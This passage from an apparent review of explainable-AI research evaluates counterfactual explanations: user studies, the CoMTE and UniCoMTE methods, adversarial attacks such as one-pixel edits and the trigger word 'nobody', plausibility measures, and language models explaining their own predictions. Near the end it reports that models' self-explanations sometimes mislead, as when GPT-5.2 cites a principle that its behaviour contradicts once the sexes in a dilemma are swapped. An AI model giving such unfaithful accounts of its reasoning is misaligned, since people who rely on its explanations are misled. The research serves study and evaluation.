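The two-feature formula was short but complete because the model was simple, whereas CoMTE's explanations are short because they leave out nearly everything about the classifier. An experiment on song recommendations by Kulesza and colleagues suggests that omission can harm understanding. Miller reports that they gave people explanations that varied in accuracy and in how many of the real causes they included. People who received accurate and complete explanations understood best how the recommender worked, though they found the explanations less worthwhile. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than accuracy, but they also advised designers not to overwhelm the reader.

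### Liking an explanation

More recent studies have asked people to rate counterfactuals or choose between them. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 85 counterfactuals from 167 people. The counterfactuals explained models' predictions of whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. Participants saw each original case beside its edited version, with the changes highlighted. They judged whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction was accurate.

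Across all 85 explanations, the correlation between the number of changed features and the average of these five ratings was between −0.1 and 0.1. With this sample size, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value from about −0.12 to 0.31, so a strong overall link between size and ratings is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

The overall figure also combines data sets with different results. For mushrooms, several measures, including the number of changes, had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with satisfaction, sufficiency of detail and the average rating. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. But their scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a lower number is a better rating, and they don't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, the result means that people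 preferred mushroom explanations with more changes. Most correlations for obesity were positive, and those for heart disease were weak and not significant, so no single rule about size fits all three data sets, whether or not they reversed the scale.

These participants also did not clearly separate understanding from liking. Their five ratings were so strongly correlated that a single factor accounted for 74% of the variation. A high understandability score in such a study may therefore mean little more than general approval.

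Domnich and colleagues studied which qualities of counterfactual explanations predict people's satisfaction with them. They analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 206 people, after excluding ten participants for unreliable answers. Each person rated overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The strongest predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether a person could realistically make the change) and trust (the belief that the change would bring about the promised result). With the other ratings held constant, one extra point for either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction on a six-point scale, compared with 0.17 for completeness and 0.08 for complexity.

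Domnich and colleagues infer that complexity is largely independent of the other qualities and that extra detail need not reduce satisfaction. This is hard to judge from their scale, which ran from −2 ("too simple") to 2 ("too complex"), with 0 as the ideal. If people dislike both extremes equally, satisfaction rises towards the middle and falls again, and the best straight line through the data is flat. We would therefore expect a small coefficient even if complexity mattered a great deal. The ratings partly show this pattern, since satisfied participants tended to choose values near 0 and dissatisfied ones chose the extremes more often. The scale also measures how complex an explanation seemed, not how many features it changed.

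Because feasibility matters to people, an explanation that involves only one change may not satisfy anyone. One of the 30 counterfactuals concerned a 31-year-old woman who had finished high school, worked 20 hours a week and earned less than average. To earn more than average, she needed a bachelor's degree. This explanation has a size of one, but getting the degree would take years.

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked people to choose between two ways of getting a rejected loan approved. In a pilot with 20 participants and 20 pairs of options, people chose the option with fewer changes about 69% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues treat this as evidence that the number of changes doesn't capture preferences well enough. But 69% is well above the 50% expected from random choices, so the result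 also supports a moderate preference for short explanations. The researchers didn't select the pairs to isolate the number of changes, so the option with fewer changes may have had other advantages.

They then interviewed 43 people, 41 of whom completed both sessions, to find out whether personal preferences would predict choices better. The cost of changing an application from $x$ to $x'$ was

$$\text{cost}(x, x') = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{Range}_i}$$

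where $\text{Range}_i$ is the range of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is how difficult this particular person finds it to change. The researchers estimated the weights from 25 choices that each person made in the first session.

Suppose an applicant gives education a weight of 3, income a weight of 1 and loan size a weight of 0.5. One option raises education by a quarter of its range, a weighted change of 0.75. Another raises income by a tenth of its range and lowers loan size by three tenths, a weighted change of 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. The second option changes more features, and by more in total, but this applicant should prefer it because its weighted change is smaller.

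In the second session, participants chose between an option with a smaller total change and one rated as less burdensome for them personally. They chose the less burdensome option 80.2% of the time, compared with only 36% in the pilot, where the researchers had set the same weights for everybody. People also had limits beyond which they rejected a change altogether. One participant refused any option that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of punctual payments.

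These choices show what people were willing to do, which matters to someone who wants a loan. An engineer who reads a CoMTE explanation usually wants to know what the classifier relies on, and nobody has to carry out the edit. The importance of feasibility and the moderate preference for fewer changes may therefore not transfer to supercomputers or heart recordings.

### Do explanations that fit several cases help?

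People should be able to apply what they learn from a high-coverage explanation to other cases. Warren and colleagues tested this with their group counterfactuals. In the training phase, 207 participants predicted whether an income model would put each of 40 people above or below $50,000. After each answer, they saw the model's prediction and an explanation. They then predicted the model's output for 40 new people without help.

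Some participants received a separate counterfactual for each case. Others received group counterfactuals, which gave five similar people the same new values. A third set of participants received the group counterfactuals with a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. The explanations were the same size in all three conditions, so size could not affect the result.

| Explanations | Accuracy on new cases | Confidence (1 to 5) | Satisfaction (sum of eight ratings) | Trust (sum of eight ratings) |
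|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 81.6% | 3.96 | 26.6 | 24.3 |
| Group | 83.9% | 3.94 | 25.8 | 24.8 |
| Group with hint | 83.2% | 4.05 | 28.5 | 25.9 |

Group counterfactuals without the hint raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, or about one more correct answer in 40. Based on the averages and standard deviations, the 95% interval for that difference is roughly −1 to 5.5 points. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in the main analysis. The group with the highest accuracy also had the lowest satisfaction, although these differences may be due to chance.

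Warren and colleagues nevertheless report "modest but definite improvements". They rely on a significant test ($p = 0.013$) for a rising trend in accuracy across three conditions: separate explanations, group explanations, and group explanations with a hint. However, average accuracy was slightly lower with the hint than without it, so the averages don't follow that order. The reported figures also match a calculation that ranks the three conditions on each of the 40 test cases. That calculation treats the cases as the sample, so it gives little assurance that different participants would show the same trend.

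The experiment may have underestimated the benefit. Participants were already right about 80% of the time during training, which left little room to improve. The researchers also drew the 40 test cases at random instead of choosing people who resembled the training groups, and an explanation with high coverage should help most with similar cases. Accuracy rose from training to testing in all three conditions, from 79.5% to 82.9% on average, but this doesn't show that the explanations worked, because participants had also seen the correct answers to 40 cases and no group received the answers without explanations.

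Showing similar cases one after another might make more difference. The order was random, so some participants saw the five members of a group close together. Accuracy tended to be higher for groups whose members appeared closer together, most clearly when participants had the hint (a correlation of −0.69 between accuracy and the gaps). But the correlations come from only eight groups of cases, and a weaker correlation appeared even with separate explanations.

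### What clinicians thought of UniCoMTE

Li and colleagues asked seven clinicians who specialise in cardiology to rate how far UniCoMTE's explanations made the diagnostic criteria for an abnormality more apparent, from 1 ("misleading") to 5 ("very helpful"). Each explanation was a plot showing the abnormal recording in black and the counterfactual in red.

The mean rating was 3.69, and the most common was 4. Explanations for right bundle branch block were rated highest, with a mean of 4.04. Those for sinus bradycardia were rated lowest, at 3.11, because the clinicians found some of them clear and disagreed about others. Only four recordings received mostly unfavourable ratings, and three of them showed sinus bradycardia.

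These results suggest that cardiologists found most of the explanations useful, but they don't show that UniCoMTE is clearer than SHAP or LIME. The clinicians rated no explanations from either of those methods, so the abstract's claim that UniCoMTE outperforms existing methods in clarity is based on the count of segments. The question was also about signs of disease, and a clinician might see those clearly in a plot but still be unable to predict how the classifier would label another recording.

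The questionnaire's description has two discrepancies. Li and colleagues selected 47 recordings, eight for each of five diagnoses and seven for atrial fibrillation, but the questionnaire had 60 items, each supposedly for one recording, and they don't explain the other 13. They also report seven participants but thank nine clinicians for taking part, one of whom is a co-author.

Some of the clinicians wanted UniCoMTE to replace more segments, because the resulting waveform would be clearer. Most of its explanations for abnormal recordings replaced only two, so for these clinicians the smallest explanation was not the easiest to understand. Li and colleagues could investigate this by comparing the ratings they already have for explanations that replaced two segments with those for explanations that replaced three or four.

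## What a small explanation with high coverage can still get wrong

An explanation can involve a single variable, flip the classifier's label in nearly every similar case and still mislead its reader. Size depends only on how many variables the edit changes, and coverage only on how the classifier responds, so an explanation can do well on both even if the edited input could not exist or its new label is wrong. The clearest examples come from research on attacking classifiers, where the aim is to cause errors rather than to explain the classifier.

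### Attacks that score well on both measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one pixel per image in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. Their search starts with 400 random candidates, each a position and a colour. In each of up to 100 rounds, it combines candidates to make new ones and keeps those that work better. Like CoMTE, it needs only the classifier's probabilities.

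Su and colleagues tested three networks on images of 1,024 pixels, some of them blurred, rotated or otherwise degraded. Changing one pixel flipped the classification of 68% of the images on average. On undegraded images, with a more restricted attack, the figure was between 23% and 35%. On larger photographs, with a different network, it was 16%. Each successful attack changed only one pixel, so no explanation of a flip could be smaller.

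Other attacks resemble explanations with high coverage. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that changes the label of most images when added to them. Their method goes through a set of images one by one. If the current pattern fails on an image, the method adds the smallest extra change that works, then scales the pattern back to keep it faint. The fooling rate of a pattern $v$ is

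$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(x_i + v) \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\bigr]$$

where $m$ is the number of images and $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's label. This is almost the formula for coverage, except that it counts any change of label on any image, while coverage counts only changes to the target class within one condition. On images that the method had not used, the fooling rate was between 77.8% and 93.7% for six networks of the time, with no pixel value changed by more than 10 when the largest value in an image averaged about 250.

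A universal pattern changes every pixel, so it scores as badly as possible on size. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) limited the pattern to 5% of the pixels. The pattern still changed the labels of 15% to 95% of images, depending on the network. But even 5% of an image is a large number of pixels, at least 2,500.

A single word can do well on both measures. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They searched for one word to add to the start of the second sentence. Of the pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, one classifier labelled 99.43% as contradictions when "nobody" was added. As an explanation, this edit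 would have a size of one and a coverage of over 99%, better than any CoMTE result except its perfect score in one condition.

Adding "championship", which negates nothing, cut the same classifier's accuracy on those pairs from 89% to 0.06%, so the failure isn't limited to words like "nobody" that might really suggest a contradiction.

### Whether an attack can also be an explanation

The same optimisation problem, finding a small change that produces a chosen label, can generate both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Researchers disagree about what separates them. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) consider them formally equivalent but different in meaning, because a person can interpret a change in income but not a change in scattered pixels. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and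 colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derive limits on the distance between their results.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the main difference between the two is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A classifier of handwritten digits that never made a mistake would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. We could still explain why it reads an image as a 3 by showing a similar image that it correctly reads as a 9.

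This distinction is the most useful one for judging explanations because it requires someone to establish the correct label of the edited input, which neither size nor coverage takes into account. Freiesleben also explains why the problem is worse for images than for tables. Training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs.

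A good defence of these edits is that they reveal what the classifier responds to. Wallace and colleagues found that their trigger words matched known biases in the training data, where a word such as "nobody" is a strong clue to a contradiction. The classifier had learned to rely on such clues instead of comparing the sentences. Freiesleben describes Ilyas and colleagues' more general version of this view, that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label well but people don't use. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the classifier's near-linear behaviour or to regions outside the data.

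The reply is convincing for an engineer who wants to debug the classifier, but less helpful to other readers. In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant could get a loan by reporting two more pets than they have. The bank would learn that its model is badly flawed, but the explanation would be poor advice for an honest applicant. The reply also works better for words than for pixels. An engineer who learns about "nobody" can look for other negations in the training data, but there is no obvious next step after learning about one altered pixel.

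### Real values in impossible combinations

An edited input is plausible if it could pass for a real case of the target class. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) treats this as the property that adversarial images lack, since they often flip the prediction and stay close to the original. *CounterFlow* (2026) makes it a formal requirement:

$$q_c(x') > \varepsilon$$

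Here $q_c$ is the probability density of real cases of the target class $c$, and $\varepsilon$ is the threshold that the density at the edited input $x'$ must exceed. Nobody knows the true density, so *CounterFlow* approximates it with a generative model.

In their 2020 preprint, Ates and colleagues write that taking series from the training set guarantees that an explanation's series are realistic. This holds for each series separately, but the combination may still be unrealistic.

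Suppose a computer has 100 GB of memory. In a leaking run, 90 GB is in use and 10 GB is free, while in the healthy distractor 30 GB is in use and 70 GB is free. If copying only the free-memory value from the distractor into the leaking run flips the prediction, the explanation has a size of one. But the modified run would have 90 GB in use and 70 GB free, which is impossible on this computer even though each value comes from a real run.

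Some classifiers keep their prediction when an edit breaks a dependency between features. The autoencoder that missed a network fault did not change its prediction when the packet counts changed without the flit counts, so its explanation needed six counters. A classifier that had not learned how these counts are connected might have changed its prediction after edits to only one or two counters. A small explanation can therefore be a sign that the classifier has missed a dependency rather than that its reasoning is simple.

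*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the nearest real case with a different label as the whole explanation. Such a case is always realistic, but in the supercomputer data it could differ from the original in all 839 series. CoMTE's edited input is certain to be a real case only if CoMTE replaces none or all of the series, but useful explanations replace only some of them.

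Researchers can estimate plausibility in several ways. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, average the distance from the edited input to real cases of the target class:

$$IP(x') = \frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x \in X^+} \text{dist}(x', x)$$

where $X^+$ is a set of those cases and a lower value is better. The average can hide a problem when the class has separate clusters. If half of all healthy computers run at 10% load and half at 90%, an edited input at 50% has an average distance of 40 points. So does one at 10%, although only the second resembles a real computer. Altmeyer and colleagues also use a second measure that compares whole distributions. Dembinsky and colleagues list measures based on the nearest training cases instead, which would separate the two inputs at once, with distances of 40 and zero.

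*ACE* (2025) uses the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded an input's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are:

$$LOF_k(x) = \frac{1}{|N_k(x)|}\sum_{z \in N_k(x)} \frac{\text{lrd}(z)}{\text{lrd}(x)}$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest training cases, and lrd is the local density, which is high when neighbours are close. A value near 1 is normal. *ACE* typically rejects an edited input when the value reaches 1.5, meaning that its neighbours' local density is on average 1.5 times its own.

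A plausible explanation can still make a classifier look better than it is. Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish plausibility (agreement with the real data) from faithfulness (agreement with what the classifier has learned). A method that searches only for plausible edits may find one even for a classifier that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. They therefore change the classifier itself, generating counterfactuals during training and penalising it when these differ from real cases of the target class.

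The new training reduced the average distance by about 10% on three of four real tabular data sets and made no significant difference on the fourth. It can also make explanations longer. In a test on handwritten digits with some pixels fixed, valid counterfactuals needed 35% more total change after the new training. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that the ordinary classifier had needed less change because it was vulnerable to small adversarial edits.

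### Where UniCoMTE's explanations failed

UniCoMTE copies real heart signals, but clinicians still gave four of its explanations mostly unfavourable ratings. Li and colleagues describe what went wrong in each.

The first, for a slow heartbeat, contained flat or distorted stretches, which the clinicians attributed to poor recording or detached leads. The filter that had removed 821 recordings did not prevent this. It pooled all the readings in a recording and rejected the recording if their standard deviation was below 0.1. A recording with one dead lead and eleven working ones would probably pass, because the working leads supply enough variation. A noisy recording would probably pass too. Checking each lead separately, or each segment before copying it, would catch more of these faults.

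In two more explanations for a slow heartbeat, the edited recording was supposed to show a normal heart, but its rate stayed at about 50 beats per minute, which is too slow. Li and colleagues trace such failures to inconsistent labels and to clinicians who apply different diagnostic criteria. The choice of distractor may add to the problem, because the closest match to a slow heartbeat may be another slow heartbeat that someone labelled normal.

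The fourth explanation was meant to remove a left bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to one side of the heart. But the edit disrupted the interval between the activity of the upper and lower chambers, and the clinicians saw a different abnormality, an atrioventricular block. If the classifier gave the result the search's target label, "normal", it was wrong, and the edit is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's main criterion. Such an error would not be surprising, because this classifier misses 36% of first-degree atrioventricular blocks in the test set.

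Another cause Li and colleagues mention is that the copied segments come from a different patient, whose heartbeat may have a different shape. They suggest adding physiological constraints to the search. A simpler precaution would be to have cardiologists diagnose the edited recordings without knowing the target class. The clinicians who answered the questionnaire knew the target and weren't asked for a diagnosis, so their answers can't show how many of the "normal" recordings a cardiologist would have called normal.

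### Checking explanations against known variables

A plausible edit may still misrepresent what the classifier relies on. Ates and colleagues tested CoMTE's faithfulness by explaining classifiers whose relevant variables they knew. They used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features to a probability. They added a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero and adjusted it until each classifier used fewer than ten variables: five for each of two supercomputer data sets, eight for the third, and nine for the hand signals.

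If $U$ is the set of variables that the classifier uses and $E$ is the set that the explanation names, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|U|}$$

An explanation that names two of five relevant variables and no irrelevant ones has 100% precision but 40% recall. Ates and colleagues compared CoMTE with LIME, SHAP and a random choice of variables, using explanations of the same size.

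CoMTE and SHAP had perfect precision on all four data sets. LIME had lower precision on two of them, so it sometimes named variables that had no effect on the classifier. Ates and colleagues suspect that LIME's random sampling is the cause.

Recall was low for every method because, according to the paper, not every variable matters to every decision. The size of the explanations also limits recall. With nine relevant variables, an explanation that names two can't have a recall above 22%, however accurate it is. Low recall is therefore partly a result of keeping explanations comprehensible, and a method could raise it by naming variables that the reader doesn't need.

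CoMTE's perfect precision is less impressive than it looks, because its search method almost guaranteed it. A variable with zero weight can't change the probability, so greedy search gains nothing by choosing it, and pruning removes it after hill climbing. Flip tests that a search can optimise directly have the same weakness. The precision test can still identify methods that choose irrelevant variables, especially when only a small share of the variables are relevant. A random choice would be correct 0.6% of the time with five relevant variables out of 839, but 37.5% of the time with nine out of 24.

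Success on a simple model is also weak evidence that a method will work on a complex one. In logistic regression, a feature changes the weighted sum by the same amount whatever the other features are, which suits a search that tries one variable at a time. In a random forest, two variables may matter only in combination, and such a search could miss them. Precision may also become less informative, because a forest with 50,000 nodes may use most of the 839 series somewhere, and then even randomly chosen variables would have high precision. The test would then need to identify the variables behind one particular decision, which are unknown.

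### Similar explanations for similar cases

Robustness, the last of Ates and colleagues' four criteria, is easy to mistake for generalisability, but it compares the explanations of similar cases instead of trying one explanation on several. Ates and colleagues measure robustness with the local Lipschitz constant:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \max_{x_j \in N_k(x)} \frac{\|\xi(x) - \xi(x_j)\|_2}{\|x - x_j\|_2}$$

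Here $N_k(x)$ contains the $k$ training cases nearest to $x$, and $\xi(x)$ is the explanation of $x$, written as a list with a 1 for every variable it names and a 0 for every other. The numerator is the square root of the number of variables that appear in only one of the two explanations, and the denominator is the distance between the two cases. The maximum selects the worst neighbour, and a lower score is better.

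Coverage and the Lipschitz value can give opposite results. One example uses the classifier that reports a fault when a computer's four readings add up to more than 10, with a distractor whose readings are all 2. Computer F has readings of 4, 3.9, 2 and 2, and computer G has 3.9, 4, 2 and 2. Greedy search replaces the highest reading with the distractor's, so it names the first reading for F and the second for G. The explanations share no readings and are 1.41 apart, while the computers are only 0.14 apart, so the Lipschitz value is $1.41/0.14 = 10$. But each explanation has a coverage of 100%, because either edit also brings the other computer's total down to exactly 10, which isn't a fault.

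The opposite can happen when the distractors differ. Computers H and I both have a first reading of 7, and their other readings add up to 6 and 9. Replacing H's first reading with 2 gives a total of 8. Computer I needs a lower value, so its explanation uses a 1 from another distractor, which gives a total of 10. Both explanations name only the first reading, so the Lipschitz value is zero, the best possible. But making H's edit to computer I gives a total of 11, which is still a fault, so the coverage of H's explanation is 0%. The Lipschitz value ignores the replacement values, which are half of a CoMTE explanation.

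CoMTE was the most robust method in Ates and colleagues' tests, which they attribute partly to its not generating random data. Its short explanations may also have helped. The numerator of the robustness measure can be at most 2 for two explanations of two variables each, but as much as 19 for two SHAP explanations of 187 features. Ates and colleagues trimmed LIME's explanations to CoMTE's length but mention no such step for SHAP in this test. They also acknowledge that explanations should differ between similar cases if the classifier behaves very differently on them, so a high value doesn't always indicate a flaw in the explanation method.

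### Matching the check to the failure

| Possible failure | Check | What can remain undetected |
|---|---|---|
| The edited input could not occur | Density or outlier score for the whole edited input | Realistic inputs with the wrong label |
| The new label is wrong | Expert diagnosis without knowledge of the target class | Errors in cases where experts disagree |
| The explanation names variables the classifier ignores | Precision on a model with known variables | Errors that arise only with complex classifiers |
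| Similar cases receive different variables | Local Lipschitz constant | Different replacement values for the same variables |

Whether to discard an explanation that fails a check depends on who will use it. *ACE* discards implausible edits, which makes sense if a loan applicant or a patient might act on them. An engineer looking for faults in a classifier should keep them and mark them as implausible, because an edit like adding "nobody" may be the quickest way to find out what the classifier has learned.

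## Applying the measures to language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its own answers without a separate method such as CoMTE or SHAP. In a self-generated counterfactual, the model states what change to the input would have altered its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have changed the rating, and the model answers that it would have predicted low risk at a pressure of 110. To test this, a researcher gives the edited case to the same model in a new conversation, where the first answer can't influence the second. The explanation is valid if the prediction changes. Unlike Huang and Chan's attribution tests on language models, this test checks a claim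 the model itself made.

### Measuring the overshoot

A valid counterfactual may still change the input far more than necessary. With ordinary text, the excess is hard to measure because there are too many possible edits to try. Mayne and colleagues therefore used three small tables, each containing every combination of its features' values, and turned the rows into sentences. The income table combines 80 ages with 24 levels of education, giving 1,920 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000. The other two tables have four features each. In one, the model predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 rows), and in the other, whether a patient has heart disease (1,936 rows). The researchers ran each model on every row, so they could look up its prediction for any edited row and find the smallest edit that would have changed the prediction.

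They measured edits by Gower's distance:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

Here $z$ is the original row, $z'$ is the edited row, $p$ is the number of features, and $\text{range}_k$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of feature $k$. Identical rows have a distance of 0, and rows at opposite extremes on every feature have a distance of 1. The excess distance is how much further the model's edit goes than the smallest edit that works, $z_{\min}$:

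$$ED = d(z, z') - d(z, z_{\min})$$

Suppose a house has 2,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor, and a model values it below $1.5 million. The model gives as its counterfactual the largest house in the table, which has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. The four changes, as shares of their ranges, are 0.84, 0.50, 0.67 and 1, and their average, the distance, is 0.75. If enlarging the house to 5,000 square feet would have been enough to raise the valuation to at least $1.5 million, the smallest distance is 0.08 and the excess distance is 0.67.

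Distance differs from the number of changed variables, which CoMTE tries to keep low. Adding one bedroom and 500 square feet changes two variables but covers a distance of 0.08, while going from one floor to four changes one variable and covers 0.25. Excess distance therefore shows how precisely a model locates the point where its label changes, but not how many changes a reader has to take in.

### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

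Mayne and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. They asked each model for any edit that would change its answer. Separately, they asked for the smallest such edit and explained Gower's distance in the prompt. The table averages the results over the seven models. Excess distance is calculated from valid edits only.

| Data | Validity, any edit | Excess distance, any edit | Validity, smallest edit | Excess distance, smallest edit |
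|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 0.13 | 36.3% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |

With a free choice of edit, OpenAI's o3 reached 100% validity on all three tables, but it overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When it had to make a house expensive, it returned the largest house in the table 46% of the time. This answer reliably flips the label but reveals almost nothing about where the model's decision boundary lies. It would also have perfect coverage, as replacing every series does in CoMTE.

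When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, average validity on the income data fell from 97.14% to 36.30%, because most edits stopped short of the boundary. The low excess distances in the last column overstate the models' performance, because they include only edits that flipped the label, and a very short edit does that only if the case was already close to the boundary. By a stricter measure, models found a smallest valid edit an average of 2.9% of the time with free edits and 14.9% of the time when the prompt asked for the smallest, and no model exceeded 32% on any table.

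Size and coverage can conflict, but every row here has an edit that is both valid and minimal, and the researchers could look it up. The models face a trade-off only because they can't locate their own boundary. Suppose a model's label changes at 5,000 square feet, but its estimate of that point could be anywhere from 4,000 to 6,000. An edit that stops at the estimate will fall short about half the time. Adding another 1,000 square feet guarantees that the label changes but can overshoot by 2,000. A better estimate would reduce both the shortfall and the overshoot.

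Mayne and colleagues checked several simpler explanations, including that the models didn't understand the distance measure. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was right in all 1,000 trials and the DeepSeek models in at least 98%, so misunderstanding the measure can't explain their failures. It may have contributed to the failures of the other models, which scored between 58% and 72%.

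Another possibility is that the labels are unstable. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, 91.4% of the invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt, so instability was at most a small part of the problem. The researchers did not repeat this check for o3, which runs only at a setting that makes its output partly random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more generally that a single run is not definitive evidence, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input.

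The most likely cause is that the models did not predict their own behaviour. In 30 reasoning traces, the larger DeepSeek model compared candidate edits by distance but treated the decision as if another model would make it. The researchers then told the model to imagine seeing each of at least five candidates in a new conversation and to predict its own answer. Validity on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance also rose, from 0.025 to 0.033. The researchers note that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

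Even the smallest valid edit may be implausible, because the tables include cases such as 17-year-olds with doctorates and five-bedroom houses of 500 square feet.

### Larger models and repeated attempts

Later work on text found much higher validity. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, or judged whether one sentence follows from another, and then edited the text as little as possible to change their own label. The table gives the validity for six models with the basic prompt. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

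| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across all the settings, each doubling in size was associated with about 12 more percentage points of validity. This happened even though the prompt asked for minimal edits, which had made validity collapse on the tables. The task probably explains part of the difference. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" reverses the sentiment of a review without precise knowledge of a boundary, whereas the price of a house depends on a numerical threshold.

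The other reason is that the edits may have been larger than necessary. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, but they could not calculate excess distance because nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked. The largest Qwen model's edits to reviews had an average edit distance of 0.22, where 1 is a complete rewrite, but changing only a word or two might have been enough for some of those reviews.

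The researchers also asked each model to list the words behind its label and then edit only those. For the largest Qwen model, this reduced the edit distance on reviews to 0.11, but validity fell from 94.0% to 82.9%. Across the ten models, the edits tended to match the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. An explanation can therefore become shorter and more convincing to people while becoming less accurate about the model.

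A model that can't predict its own label could instead test its edits. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) does this with a method called iFlip. A language model edits a text and a classifier labels the result. If the label hasn't changed, the language model receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or a written critique, and tries again up to five times. Compared with three earlier methods, iFlip raised validity by a relative 78.8%, while similarity to the original text fell by 4.95%.

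Most of the improvement probably came from checking and trying again. When a 7-billion-parameter language model edited news articles, one earlier single-attempt method flipped 30.8% of the labels. Repeated attempts without feedback flipped 74.2%, and the best kind of feedback raised this to 80.2%. Stopping at the first success also helped, because further editing sometimes undid a flip.

iFlip does not test self-knowledge, since the language model was editing texts for a separate and much smaller classifier. But the same loop would work for a model's own answers, with a real run on each candidate in place of the imagined ones that had failed to help DeepSeek. The result would be a search like CoMTE's, and its validity would depend on the tests more than on anything the model could report unaided.

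These studies do not show that newer models have narrowed the gap between valid and minimal edits. The newest self-explaining model they tested is o3, from April 2025. Kalyvas and colleagues published in 2026 but tested older models. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between general ability and performance among the seven models they tested. Running current models on the same three tables would show whether the gap has narrowed.

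### Predicting answers to changed questions

An explanation can also generalise by helping a reader predict the model's answers to other questions, which researchers call counterfactual simulatability. An observer sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question, once without the explanation and once with it. Unlike coverage, this measure doesn't involve applying an edit from one case to others, and correctly predicting that an answer will stay the same counts as much as correctly predicting that it will flip.

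*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models explained their answers in free text, without having to name a counterfactual. Most of the questions described people or patients from real data sets, and the changed question described another real case that differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

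$$NSG = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 more correct predictions per hundred. Scores rose with model size in the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

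The researchers then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. These substitutes scored between 28.0% and 33.2%, and the models' own explanations scored between 1.7 and 4.3 points higher. The models' own explanations were therefore slightly more informative, but explanations from another capable model provided most of the benefit.

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were worse than none, leading all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve.

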